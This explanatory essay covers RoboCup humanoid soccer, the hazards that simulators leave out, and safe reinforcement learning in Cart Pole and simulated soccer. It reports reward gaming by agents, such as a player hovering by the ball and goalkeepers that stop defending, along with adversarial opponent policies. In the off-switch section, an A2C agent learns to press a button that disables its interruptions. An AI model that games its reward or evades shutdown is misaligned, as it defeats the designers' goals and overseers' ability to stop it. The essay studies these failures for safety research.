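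Even with a few robots missing, the 11 vs 11 humanoid game at RoboCup 2026 was a big step towards the team game that simulated players have had since 1997. Nakagawa was impressed by B-Human's footwork and how its robots stayed up in collisions and still kicked the ball. B-Human had programmed the movements itself instead of using the manufacturer's. Ubbo Visser, the RoboCup Federation's president, said that new hardware and AI had put humanoid soccer "on another level" (Smith, 2026, *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026*).

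Global Times' *Chinese team defends RoboCup 2026 title* (2026) cites experts who thought the robots were still far behind human players overall but improving much faster than before. Robots stumbled and collided in the final of the main humanoid competition, then got up and played on, according to Atlas News (2026). The winning team's leader told the same outlet that the team's ultimate goal was to be the FIFA champion in 2050.

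RoboCup aims for a team of robots to beat the human World Cup champions by 2050 under FIFA's official rules. Those rules would bring back most of what simulators and robot leagues leave out, including a full-size pitch, 90 minutes of play and a referee who doesn't send decisions by computer. The match would also need contact rules that protect the human players. Robots took 24 years to progress from the slow penalties of 2002 to the match in Incheon, and the same amount of time remains until 2050.

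Nakagawa questions whether RoboCup's present rules lead toward a team that can beat human adults. Each size division has an upper limit but no clear lower one, so teams can gain an advantage by choosing small, light robots that move quickly. This is a sensible way to win a RoboCup match, but beating human adults will probably require larger robots. A minimum height would remove the advantage, though matches might be slower for a few years.

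## Hazards that the simulations leave out

A robot big enough to play against human adults could also injure one, and it would damage itself more than a smaller robot would when it fell. Neither Cart Pole nor simulated soccer includes either harm. In Cart Pole, when the pole falls, the program loses only the points it could still have earned, and the cart is never damaged. Running off the end of the track is penalized no more than dropping the pole, though on a physical rig the cart would hit something. Simulated soccer players also restart undamaged, and there are no people near the pitch for them to injure.

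An agent learns to avoid an outcome only if that outcome lowers its reward, either through a penalty or because the simulated physics makes later rewards harder to earn. If simulated gears can't break, the agent has no reason to look after them.

### Broken knees and a forward lean

Early versions of DeepMind's soccer policy damaged the robots. Haarnoja and colleagues found that fast gaits and hard kicks often broke gears in the knees, because of the impacts between the feet and the floor or the ball. The simulator could calculate these forces, but they cost the agent nothing. The team therefore added a penalty for peaks in knee torque above 5 newton-metres. One way to write it is

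c = Σ_knees ∫ max(0, |τ(t)| − 5) dt

where τ is the torque that impacts put on a knee. The simulated motor can deliver at most 4.1 newton-metres, less than the threshold, so the agent can work its knees hard for free and pays only for heavy knocks.

The penalty had a weight of 0.01. Suppose a landing puts 9 newton-metres on one knee and the penalty counts the excess at each control step (a fortieth of a second). The agent then loses 0.04 points on that step, which cancels most of the roughly 0.06 it earns for running at 0.57 metres per second. But a goal earns 1,000 points, so a damaging kick is still worthwhile if it makes a goal even slightly more likely. The team reports that the resulting policies "rarely broke knee gears", which implies that some gears still broke.

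The forward lean was a different problem, because the agent already had a good reason not to fall. In full matches it lost half a point for every control step it spent on the ground, or roughly 15 points for a fall from which it got up in 0.73 seconds. Leaning forward made the simulated robot faster, evidently without making it fall often enough to matter, but a real robot that leaned often lost its balance. Instead of correcting the physics, the team rewarded the agent for keeping its torso upright:

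u(β) = 1 if β ≤ 0.2

u(β) = (0.4 − β)/0.2 if 0.2 < β < 0.4

u(β) = 0 if β ≥ 0.4

Here β is the tilt in radians. The robot receives the full reward up to about 11.5 degrees, half of it at 17 degrees and none beyond 23. In full matches this reward had a weight of 0.02, while running straight at the ball earned 0.15 points for each metre per second of speed. Leaving aside any effect on scoring, leaning past 23 degrees therefore increased the total reward only if it added more than 0.13 metres per second to the robot's speed towards the ball.

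Under the final policy, the real robot still leaned forward as it walked. In turning tests, it still fell in 3 of 13 attempts, whereas it stayed upright in all 10 attempts with the scripted turn, which was a quarter as fast. The team repeated the attempts that ended in falls, so its figure for turning speed excludes them.

The team tested removing some of the rewards for speed, but kept the knee penalty and the upright reward in every test because it considered them necessary for transfer. The evidence for these two terms is therefore the team's experience before and after adding them, and other parts of the training may have changed between the two.

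A weighted penalty also lets the agent trade damage for goals. Haarnoja's team suggests constrained reinforcement learning as a possible improvement, which in this case could mean solving

maximize E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ d

With a limit d on the expected strain, extra goals can't make up for excess strain. But d limits only the average, so a robot can stay within it and still break a gear in a single very hard landing.

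The team handled other hazards by changing the robot or the room. The robot's hook-shaped metal forearms sometimes snagged on its own cables, so the team printed new forearms. The team also fitted bumpers to the torso, altered the hips to spread the load, and covered the pitch with rubber tiles.

### Damage that builds up

As the robots played, their hip joints worked loose and their joint sensors drifted out of calibration, so performance fell quickly and the team had to service the robots regularly. The simulated robots began every attempt in good repair, and their motors never weakened as a battery drained.

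Training included errors of up to 2.9 degrees in the joint angles, which may have helped the robot cope with a badly calibrated sensor. But each error stayed the same for a whole attempt, whereas a loose hip can shift during a single stride.

Even if the simulated hips could wear out, the agent would have had almost no reason to protect them. Haarnoja and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 and 40 control steps per second, so a cost that arrives a minute later counts for only

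0.99²⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹¹

of its full size. Attempts also lasted no more than 50 seconds, so damage that took hours to appear would never have affected the score. The knee penalty avoids this difficulty because it charges the agent for the strain straight away, without waiting for the gear to break.

### Switching a motor back and forth

Cart Pole leaves out a similar hazard. On a physical rig, every reversal of the push jerks the motor and whatever it drives, but in Gym the program can reverse a full-strength push fifty times a second without losing a point.

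Xu and Tran's first swing-up policy broke their cart's wheel, although the reward already subtracted 100 points for running off the track and 0.01u² at each step for applying a voltage u. These penalties did not penalize switching itself, because the policy lost one point per step whether it held the motor at 10 volts or flipped it between 10 and −10. Xu and Tran explain that maximizing reward step by step tends to produce switching between extremes. Shorter steps usually make a simulation more accurate, but they also let the policy switch faster.

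Their remedy was a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes from the policy's commands:

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + (h/τ)(xₜ − yₜ)

Here x is the voltage the policy commands, y is the voltage the motor gets, h is the step length of 0.01 seconds, and τ is 0.3 seconds. At each step, the motor's voltage moves a thirtieth of the way towards the command. If the policy jumps from −10 to 10 volts, the motor's voltage rises by only 0.67 volts in the first step, or 67 volts per second. In the run that broke the wheel, the motor's voltage had changed by more than 750 volts per second.

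Xu and Tran used the filter in training as well as on the rig, so the policy could learn to control a cart that responded slowly. They chose a strong filter to protect the equipment and think that tuning it could improve performance.

The same technique helps larger machines. *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026) describes learned policies that tip up and balance a skid-steer loader, a compact construction vehicle with a bucket at the front. Its filter keeps 80 percent of the previous command, as does the filter on DeepMind's soccer robots. The balancing policy could run on the machine without the filter, but it behaved better with it. The project also trained a policy to land the loader softly. In the reward for tipping the loader up, the penalty for touching the ground with the rear underside increased during training.

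Engineers can also train the policy itself to be smooth. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a quadrotor drone and cut its power consumption by almost 80 percent. Another common method, according to *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (2025), is to penalize differences between consecutive actions. On Xu and Tran's rig, this would have penalized flipping the voltage but not holding it steady.

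### Finding hazards by breaking things

Both teams discovered these hazards on hardware, not in simulation, and only then changed the training. Simulation helped them avoid repeating the damage.

Supporters of simulation can reply that training on the real robots would have done far more damage. DeepMind's three training runs totalled 912 days of simulated practice, which took ten days of computing because many copies of the robot practised at once. A real OP3 that ran for ten minutes per charge would need more than 130,000 charges to practise for that long. It would also be shoved about 40 million times, at roughly one shove every two seconds. Training on hardware broke servos even on Böhm and colleagues' small pendulum rig. Haarnoja and colleagues say that training legged robots on hardware can give better performance, but that safety concerns and the amount of practice needed have so far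 limited it to a small range of behaviours.

This is a convincing reply about the amount of damage. A few broken gears are a low price for two and a half years of practice. But finding hazards this way is acceptable only when the first accident is cheap, and accidents become more serious as robots grow. If a robot of mass m and height H has its centre of mass halfway up, toppling to the floor releases about

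E = mgH/2

An OP3 releases 9 joules when it falls over, and a T1 releases about 180. RoboCup's *Newsletter #2* limits robots in the largest division to 80 kilograms and 190 centimetres in 2026, and a robot of that size would release about 745 joules. Haarnoja's team says it did not consider the additional challenges of a larger robot.

Some of the damage was probably avoidable. The simulator could already calculate the forces on the knees, and someone could have compared them with the load the gears could withstand. Xu and Tran reproduced the violent switching in simulation by adding noise, but only after the wheel had broken. Both checks are easy once someone knows what to look for. It is much harder to think of checking whether a forearm will catch on a cable, especially if the simulated robot has no cables.

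### Robots near people

DeepMind's policy received the positions of the ball, the opponent and the goals, but no information about people. Its reward included a penalty for moving towards an opponent less than a metre away, with 50 times the weight of the reward for staying upright, but a referee who stepped onto the pitch would not have triggered that penalty.

Physical leagues handle this danger partly through the rules of play. *RC HL 2024 Rules* (2024), written for RoboCup's former humanoid league, made it a foul to fall into another robot or walk into it carelessly at speed. Even gentle pushing became a foul after four or five seconds. In the smallest size class, people had to stay off the field while the ball was in play, and each team could have only one handler, who could not touch the other team's robots.

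Larger humanoid robots used to have a handler walking behind each of them in case they fell. RoboCup trustee Alessandra Rossi says in Robohub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* (2026) that this had ended by the 2025 competition. The handlers were there to protect the robots, but removing them also keeps more people out of the robots' way. But Rossi also played in a match between humans and the 2025 winners, and found the robots surprisingly fast.

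Heavier robots have since become more common. UT Austin (2026) reports that many teams adopted the 30-kilogram T1 and the number of teams in its competition rose from 4 in 2025 to 22 in 2026. Before that year's event, RoboCup (2026) separated ordinary fouls from dangerous ones. A blue card brings a time penalty for an ordinary foul, while yellow and red cards are for behaviour that could damage the field, other robots or participants. A referee can show a red card immediately if a collision causes damage or seems likely to happen again.

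RoboCup's Middle Size League, which uses wheeled robots, has more specific protections for people. RoboCup's *Rulechanges 2025* (2025) limits robots to one metre per second within 1.5 metres of anyone on the field. Each robot needs a soft border three centimetres thick, and no kick may send the ball faster than 80 kilometres per hour. The emergency stop must cut off every actuator, so that a kicking device can't fire after the wheels have stopped.

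Some teams add their own safeguards. B-Human's *Change Log 2026* (2026) describes a wireless switch that can halt all the robots during development and practice matches. The team had also replaced its walking, kicking and standing-up motions with learned policies. The switch is useful with such policies because it works even when nobody has foreseen what they will do.

Other humanoid sports have had serious accidents. On 15 August 2025, during the 1,500-metre race at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a Unitree H1 ran into a staff member. Newsflare's *Crowd shocked as robot runner knocks over human at race in China* reports that the robot knocked the man flat and kept running. Asia Business Daily's *Charging Ahead Despite a Person in Front* treats the collision as evidence of a basic limitation of current humanoids. The collision isn't clear evidence against training in simulation,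 because a missing sensor or an inattentive operator could cause the same kind of accident.

The robots' speed leaves little time to react. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *World's First Robot Olympics Features Soccer, Kickboxing and Lots of Falling Down* (2025), the winning H1 finished in 6 minutes 29 seconds, an average of 3.9 metres per second. At that speed, a robot crosses the Middle Size League's 1.5-metre zone in 0.4 seconds. In the same race, one robot's head came off on a bend and another lost an arm in a fall.

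A year later, a robot at the Games ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds. AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reports that the robot and several others then crashed into a padded barrier beyond the finish. Sparks flew from some of them, and staff sprayed the fallen robots with fire extinguishers. Stopping is a separate skill from sprinting, and an agent would have no reason to learn it in a simulated race that ended at the finish line.

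RoboCup's *Newsletter #1* lists the H1 among the robots that teams may use. RoboCup eventually wants only two size categories, one for playing with children up to age ten and one for playing with teenagers and adults. Teams could easily add a reward penalty for exceeding a speed limit near people, but to train with it they would also need simulated people who run, change direction and fall over as unpredictably as real ones.

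## What safety experiments in Cart Pole and simulated soccer can show

Researchers have also used both tasks to study safety, usually without a robot. Some experiments show that a certain kind of failure can happen, and a single example is enough to show this even if the simulated physics is crude. Others rank training methods by safety, but the rankings depend much more on the test conditions. A few try to prove that a controller won't fail, and such a proof applies to a real machine only if its assumptions about that machine are true.

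### Soccer rewards that backfired

A reward exploit is behaviour that earns high reward without doing what the designer wanted. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) measure such exploits by testing agents on small grids. Each task has a reward R, which the agent receives, and a score R*, which is hidden from the agent and measures how well it does what the designer wants. An exploit scores high on R and low on R*.

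In soccer, R* is roughly the result of the match. Untrained players hardly ever score, so designers often add smaller rewards for useful steps along the way, which is called reward shaping. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a soccer program by David Andre and Astro Teller that earned a reward for touching the ball. The player learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as possible.

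Suppose a touch earns 0.1 points and a goal earns 5. A player that scores after three touches gets 5.3 points, while one that hovers for a minute and touches the ball once a second gets 6. Hovering is therefore the better policy under R, even though it never wins a match.

Ng and colleagues traced several well-known problems of this kind to extra rewards that don't come from a potential function. Such a function, Φ, gives each situation a value, and the agent's extra reward is the change in that value from one step to the next:

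F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When we add up these rewards over an attempt of T steps, with the usual discounting, everything between the start and the end cancels:

Σₜ γᵗF(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If Φ is higher near the ball, the player gains points by approaching it and loses them by leaving. Staying there and tapping the ball earns nothing more. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows that good policies for the modified reward are then also good for the original one.

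*Evolving Team Darwin United* describes a team that Andre and Teller evolved for RoboCup's 2D league in 1998. Their scoring rules would have discouraged the hovering player, though the paper doesn't mention it. A player got credit for a kick only if the ball then rolled out of kicking range. Getting near the ball could change a player's score by at most a thousandth of a point, kicking by a hundredth and the ball's position by a tenth. A goal was worth a whole point, and winning instead of losing was worth 30, so once a team could score, it had almost nothing to gain from the smaller rewards.

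The Japanese company Ghelia had similar trouble with a four-a-side game for Sony's small toio robots. In an interview by Navarro (2021) in *Made with Unity*, its developers explain that the simulated players scored many own goals at first. When the developers penalized own goals, the goalkeepers stopped defending. When the developers rewarded players for moving the ball, both teams pushed it back and forth without scoring. The developers settled on one point for scoring and minus one for conceding.

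The developers don't say why the goalkeepers gave up, but one likely reason is that touching the ball had become risky. Suppose a goalkeeper that goes for the ball causes an own goal with probability p, and one that stays away lets the opponents score with probability q. If the goalkeeper loses a point only for own goals, it loses p points on average by going for the ball and none by staying away. If it loses a point for every goal conceded, it should go for the ball whenever p is less than q.

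Haarnoja and colleagues describe the way DeepMind's agents rolled on the ground as a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy don't improve it even though a much better policy exists. The agents probably weren't exploiting their reward, because walking to the ball and scoring would have earned more. They found that better policy once the team had taught them getting up and shooting as separate skills. The hovering player, by contrast, needed a different reward, because better training would only have made it hover more efficiently.

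A reward exploit can carry over to a physical robot if the robot is able to perform it. A small wheeled robot can easily hover by a ball, keep away from its own goal or push the ball back and forth. If it learned from the same rewards, it would have the same incentive to do these things, however crude the simulation where they were first noticed. Exploits of a simulator's physics may not carry over. For example, the navigation policies that slid along walls in simulation couldn't do so on a real robot.

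Ghelia corrected its rewards in simulation, but the physical robots had other problems. A slightly tilted floor could disrupt the policy, the ball sometimes rebounded differently, and the camera had to be positioned to within millimetres. The developers also couldn't find a reward that stopped the robots from colliding as they returned to their places after a goal, so they prevented these collisions with hand-written rules.

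DeepMind (2020) calls such exploits common and had collected around 60 examples from many kinds of task. These examples are a good reason to look for exploits in any new reward, but designers can't use them to estimate how likely an exploit is, because nobody keeps a matching list of rewards that worked.

### The goalkeeper that never stood up

An agent with a sensible reward can still fail against an opponent unlike those it has faced. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues looked for such failures in games between two simulated humanoids. In one game, a penalty shoot-out, the kicker won if the ball went between the posts. Otherwise the goalkeeper won, provided it had stayed near the goal. Other researchers had trained the kickers for at least 680 million steps against past versions of their opponents, a method meant to prepare them for many styles of play.

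Gleave and colleagues froze a kicker's policy, π_k, and trained a new goalkeeper to beat it. Freezing the policy makes the kicker part of the goalkeeper's surroundings:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_k(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

Here a is the goalkeeper's action and b is the kicker's. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then find a good policy for the goalkeeper without access to the kicker's network. Training the goalkeeper took 20 million steps, less than 3 percent of the number used to train the kicker.

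The new goalkeeper never stood up. It lay on the ground in positions that made the kicker play badly, and against a typical kicker it won more often than the best normally trained goalkeeper. But the kickers were unreliable enough that goalkeepers that moved at random or lay limp won up to 30 to 50 percent of the time, so a win is weak evidence that the goalkeeper confused the kicker.

A second game, in which a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it, gives clearer evidence. Limp and random blockers won less than 1 percent of these games. A blocker trained to beat one particular runner won 86 percent, again without standing up. To find out whether the blocker was confusing the runner or just getting in the way, the team blinded the runner to it by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical value.

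| Blocker | Games won against the normal runner | Games won against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 47% | 78% |
| Trained to beat this runner | 86% | At most 1% |

Blinding the runner made it do worse against the normal blocker, as expected, but almost completely protected it from the adversarial one. The adversarial blocker must therefore have won mainly through what the runner saw. Gleave and colleagues found a similar but less clear pattern in their other games, including the shoot-out.

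The researchers also retrained the runner against the blocker that had beaten it, and the blocker's win rate fell from 87 percent to about 10 percent. But when they trained a new blocker against the improved runner, it won at least as often as the first one had. The new blocker won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, which is easier to explain than how the first one won.

These results show that a policy can beat many normal opponents and still have a serious weakness that a few days of matches would not reveal. That conclusion doesn't depend much on MuJoCo's physics. It is harder to say whether a particular soccer robot has such a weakness, because that depends on what the robot observes. In a sumo game, the attack was much less effective between four-legged players, which each observed 15 numbers describing the opponent's joints, than between humanoids, which observed 24.

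DeepMind's soccer robots observed only two things about their opponent, its position and velocity on the pitch, which came to four numbers. An opponent lying still would have looked the same to them as one standing still in the same place. Odd postures would therefore probably have had difficulty confusing them, though odd movements around the pitch might have caused trouble. A robot that watches its opponents through a camera takes in far more information about them and may be easier to confuse.

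An attacker also needs a lot of practice against the same policy. At the 40 decisions per second of DeepMind's robots, 20 million steps would take almost six days of non-stop play. Practice is much easier to get in RoboCup's 2D league, where a rival can play a leading team's published program as often as it likes. Anyone with a good simulation of a physical robot and a copy of its policy could practise there too, but the attack would then have to work on the real robot despite the reality gap.

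Cart Pole has no opponent, so it can't reveal this kind of failure. One could add a second agent that shoves the cart, but the policy's input would still be only four numbers, and the opponent could change them only by moving the cart and pole.

### Ranking methods by safety

Someone building a robot usually knows that it could fail and wants to know which training method makes failure less likely. *safe-control-gym* was designed for such comparisons. It adds constraints to Cart Pole, each written as a function of the state x and the push u that must not go above zero:

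c(x, u) ≤ 0

For example, the constraint |position| − 0.2 ≤ 0 requires the cart to stay within 20 centimetres of the centre. Researchers can also add noise or sudden jolts to the pushes and the readings, vary the masses and the pole's length, or apply outside forces such as wind. They can then compare how much of the time each controller breaks a constraint.

The paper compares several controllers on Cart Pole. One is PPO, which has no built-in way to handle constraints. Another adds a "safety layer", a network that learns which pushes would break a constraint and adjusts them. A third, GP-MPC, plans several steps ahead using a model of the cart and pole that it corrects with data. The last uses a safety filter based on a model and a learned correction.

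GP-MPC and the filter needed much less data than the safety layer to stop breaking constraints, even though GP-MPC began with parameters overestimated by 150 percent. After training, all three broke constraints at similarly low rates. PPO alone also improved but didn't match GP-MPC or the filter.

The methods ranked differently under different disturbances, so it makes little sense to call one more robust without naming the disturbance. Training PPO on poles of different lengths made it better at handling an unfamiliar length. RAP, which trains a policy against opponents that disturb its pushes, coped well with noisy pushes but less well with an unfamiliar pole.

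This lesson probably applies to physical machines, because it matches what happened when soccer robots encountered errors that nobody had varied in training. The ranking is less likely to hold there. The paper attributes GP-MPC's efficient learning largely to its reasonable starting model. That model had the wrong numbers but roughly the right equations, whereas a real rig can have delays and dry friction that the equations leave out.

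Researchers also define safety differently. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Cart Pole controller is safe while the cart stays within 0.2 metres of the centre. In *Fuz-RL* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, the controller is safe while the pole's angle stays within 0.2, or about 11.5 degrees if the unit is radians.

The two limits can conflict. If Gym's pole starts at rest with a lean of 0.2 radians, its midpoint is about 10 centimetres to one side of the hinge. The cart has to move further than that in the same direction to bring the pole upright and stop it there. A controller that limits the cart's movement may have to let the pole lean for longer, and one that corrects every lean quickly may push the cart past its position limit. A method could easily rank first under one definition and last under the other.

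OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) tests methods on a different problem, moving through a cluttered space without hitting things. Its three simulated robots are a simple one that slides on a plane, a car, and a four-legged robot called Doggo. They have to reach a goal, press buttons or push an object. Every unsafe contact adds to a cost, separate from the reward.

As in the constrained learning that Haarnoja and colleagues suggested for their robots, the designer sets a limit d on the average cost. One approach, called Lagrangian, charges the agent a fine λ for each unit of cost and keeps adjusting it:

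λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

C is the agent's recent average cost, and η sets how quickly the fine changes. If the robot hits too many things, the fine rises until it outweighs any reward gained by hitting them. OpenAI found that Lagrangian methods did surprisingly well against Constrained Policy Optimization, a more elaborate method, which contradicted an earlier result. Since simulated tests can differ on which method is better, their rankings may not hold on a physical robot.

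Safety Gym also leaves out falling, the main hazard for a humanoid. Doggo stays on its feet even when it moves its joints at random, so a method that does well with it has learned to avoid clutter but not necessarily to avoid falling.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that *safe-control-gym* may suit research on moving from simulation to reality better than Safety Gym, because it can imitate more of the imperfections of real robots. This is plausible, but the judgement is based on the benchmark's features, and someone still has to compare its rankings with results on hardware.

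Xu and Tran's 2026 swing-up experiments are a small check of this kind, although they measured success rather than constraint violations. Testing with severe simulated noise singled out the one policy that later worked on the rig, while testing with moderate noise did not. Harsh disturbances may therefore predict safety better than mild ones, but this could be luck, since the result rests on one success on one rig.

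A larger check would be cheap for Cart Pole. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two methods that break a constraint in shares p₁ and p₂ of their runs, one needs about

n ≈ 7.8 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs of each. If the shares are 5 and 10 percent, n is about 430. At ten seconds a run, each method would need 72 minutes on the rig, plus the time to reset the pole. One could then calculate the sim-to-real correlation for constraint violations in the same way as for success. The same test on a humanoid would take much longer, and many of the violations would be falls.

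### An off-switch for Cart Pole

According to Leike and colleagues, OpenAI's Gym once included a few safety tasks, all based on Cart Pole, and some were for studying interruptions such as shutdown. Engineers need to be able to stop a robot at any time, but an agent that loses reward whenever someone stops it has a reason to avoid being stopped.

Richard Möhn, who experimented with the shutdown version, says it has the same physics as the ordinary task. It differs only in that the program interrupts the learner when the cart goes more than 1.0 units right of centre, and signals the interruption in the observation. In a May 2018 note, Möhn reported that Gym's safety tasks had apparently disappeared from its website.

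Möhn used the task to compare two learning algorithms, Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning. Both learn estimates of future reward, Q(s, a), and after each step they move the latest estimate towards a target. In their simplest forms, the targets are:

Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)

Sarsa's target uses a′, the action the agent actually takes next, while Q-learning's target uses the best available action, whether or not the agent takes it. If a person sometimes overrides the agent's action, the values Sarsa learns therefore reflect the overrides, and the agent may avoid situations where they happen. Theorists have shown that, under certain conditions, Q-learning still learns the policy it would have learned without the overrides. One condition is that the agent keeps visiting every situation.

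Gym's off-switch, by contrast, ends the attempt, so the agent loses every point it could still have earned. An interruption at step 100 of 500 can lose the agent up to 400 points, and that loss affects what both algorithms learn. In terms of reward, the off-switch is equivalent to a nearer edge of the track. An agent that learns to stay left of 1.0 is doing the same thing as one that learns to stay away from the ordinary limit at 2.4.

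Even this simple effect was hard to measure. Möhn's *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning* concluded from a first version of the experiment that interruptions noticeably changed the agents' behaviour, but Möhn later withdrew that conclusion. Möhn then repeated the work with ten times as much data, running each algorithm with and without interruptions for at least 156 rounds of 200 attempts, and made the comparison fair by ignoring everything the uninterrupted agents did after they first crossed 1.0.

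| Algorithm | Average position, uninterrupted | Average position, interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ) | −0.056 | −0.116 |
| Q-learning | −0.074 | −0.160 |

The interrupted agents stayed slightly further left, by 0.06 and 0.09 units. But the cart's position typically varied by 0.4 to 0.5 units, and the averages took a long time to settle. Möhn ended up with "more questions than answers" and wasn't sure the comparison was fair.

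The agent also had no way to interfere with the switch. It could only push left or right, and its observations included neither the switch nor the person operating it. Experiments with such an agent can show at most whether interruptions bias a learning algorithm. Möhn listed giving the agent a way to disable the interruptions as an idea for later work.

Leike and colleagues built that option into one of their gridworlds. The agent must walk through a corridor to a goal worth 50 points, and loses a point for every step. One square in the corridor has a 50 percent chance of interrupting the agent by holding it there until the attempt ends after 100 steps. The agent can take a longer route over a button that disables the interruption.

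If the direct route takes 6 steps, for example, the agent earns 44 points when nothing stops it and −100 when it gets stuck, for an average of −28. If the route over the button takes 12 steps, the agent always earns 38. The hidden score R* counts only the attempts without an interruption, so the direct route scores higher on it, 44 to 38.

According to DeepMind (2017), an algorithm called A2C learned to press the button, while another, Rainbow, went straight to the goal. Rainbow builds on Q-learning, so this fits the theory, although the theory assumes that an interruption overrides the agent's action rather than holding the agent in place.

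A2C's result shows that an agent can prevent shutdown without understanding it, provided that interruptions reduce its reward and some action stops them. A physical robot that learned while operating under those conditions would have the same incentive. But if a soccer robot runs a finished policy from simulation, was never interrupted in training, and has a wireless emergency stop held by a person, it has had no opportunity to learn to avoid the switch.

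Leike and colleagues treat their gridworlds as minimal checks, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a simple setting is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one. This makes sense for A2C, since adding squares wouldn't remove the incentive to press the button. But Rainbow's success is weak evidence that it would leave an off-switch alone elsewhere. Even a failure in Gym's Cart Pole would have meant little, because an agent that avoids the right-hand side of the track hasn't resisted anyone.

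### Proving that a controller won't fail

Testing can find failures but can't prove that there are none. Gleave and colleagues note that when their method finds an opponent that beats a policy, the policy is at least that weak, but such an opponent may exist even if the method doesn't find one. A mathematical proof can cover every situation within stated limits, and Cart Pole is small enough to make such proofs practical.

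One way to prove that a controller is safe is to find a set of acceptable states from which its next step always leads back into the set. If the cart and pole start inside the set, they can never leave it. The proof is difficult because it has to cover infinitely many states, so one has to work out what the controller does across a whole region at once.

For a controller that pushes right whenever w · s is positive, this is simple. Take a box of states with centre c that extends a distance rᵢ either way in each of the four numbers. Everywhere in the box,

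w · c − Σᵢ |wᵢ|rᵢ ≤ w · s ≤ w · c + Σᵢ |wᵢ|rᵢ

If the left-hand side is positive, the controller pushes right throughout the box. The equations of motion then give a region that contains every possible next state. If a box is too large to give a clear answer, we divide it and try again. For a neural network, a program can calculate similar bounds layer by layer.

Dividing each of Cart Pole's four numbers into 50 intervals gives 6.25 million boxes, which a computer can handle. A humanoid has 20 or more joints, and dividing 20 joint angles into ten intervals each gives 10²⁰ boxes, without counting speeds or the ball. Practical methods are more efficient than this, but Gleave and colleagues wrote in 2019 that verification worked only in simple environments where the disturbances had few dimensions.

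Osbert Bastani and colleagues made verification easier by training a decision tree to imitate a neural network and then verifying the tree. Cart Pole was one of their examples. The proof applies only to the tree, so the tree has to control the cart. The original network may behave differently in states that the tree's training didn't cover.

Another way is to leave the network unverified and check each of its commands. *safe-control-gym* includes a filter of this kind, called a control barrier function. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. Whenever the policy proposes a push u_π, the filter applies the closest push u that satisfies

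dh/dt ≥ −κh(x)

where κ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h is large and the policy can do almost anything. Near the edge, h can fall only slowly, and at the edge it can't fall at all. The filter uses a model to predict how each push will change h, so an error in the model can make it approve an unsafe push. The paper explains that a neural network can learn to correct such errors, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate the correction is.

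### How far a proof reaches

A proof about simulated Cart Pole can cover a real cart and pole if the simulation's error at each step has a known limit. Here, the pole's state means the combination of its tilt and speed that grows by itself. Suppose that after each 0.02-second step, the real state is within e of what the model predicts from the previous state.

Existing differences grow as well. At the growth rate λ of Gym's pole, they increase by a factor of a = e^(0.02λ) ≈ 1.083 per step (the e in this factor is the mathematical constant). If Dₙ is the difference after n steps without feedback, then

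Dₙ₊₁ ≤ aDₙ + e

and, starting from no difference,

Dₙ ≤ e(aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1)

After 50 steps, or one second, the limit is about 630e. If the model is off by 0.01 degrees per step, its prediction could be off by more than six degrees after a second.

Feedback changes this completely. Suppose the controller can vary the strength of its push and shrinks any existing difference by 5 percent per step. Replacing a with 0.95 gives

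Dₙ ≤ e(1 − 0.95ⁿ)/0.05 < 20e

The same error of 0.01 degrees now adds up to less than 0.2 degrees, however long the controller runs. This is why a controller can work on a rig even when its model can't predict the pole's position a few seconds ahead.

Whether 20e is small enough depends on what the model leaves out. For a cart and pole with Gym's masses and 1.1 newtons of dry friction, a model without friction has an e of about half a degree, so 20e is nearly 10 degrees. To guarantee that the real pole stays within Gym's limit of 12 degrees, the proof would have to show that the simulated pole stays within about 2 degrees. Adding measured friction to the model would reduce e and allow the simulated pole a wider range.

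An unmodelled delay is worse. If the controller changes its push by 10 newtons and the change arrives one step late, the error for that step is about 4.4 degrees. If that could happen at every step, the bound, 20e, would be 88 degrees, which is too large to be useful. The real pole might still stay up, because the bound assumes that every error pushes the pole the same way, while errors from late pushes often cancel. To get a useful guarantee, one would have to include the delay in the model and prove the controller safe again.

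The remaining difficulty is knowing e. An engineer can record the rig, compare each step with the model's prediction and note the largest error, but a larger one may occur later. If the error stays within a chosen limit for N independent steps, one can be 95 percent confident that it exceeds that limit in fewer than about 3/N of all steps. At 50 steps per second, a minute on the rig gives 3,000 steps and reduces that fraction to 0.1 percent, which still allows an average of one excessive error every 20 seconds. The evidence is weaker than this suggests because neighbouring steps are not independent.

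One larger error need not cause a failure, since feedback halves it within 14 steps, but several in a row could take the pole outside the range that the proof covers. Such runs of errors are most likely when the machine has changed, such as when a rig's wheel has worn or a soccer robot's battery is draining, so engineers have to keep checking e for as long as they rely on the proof.
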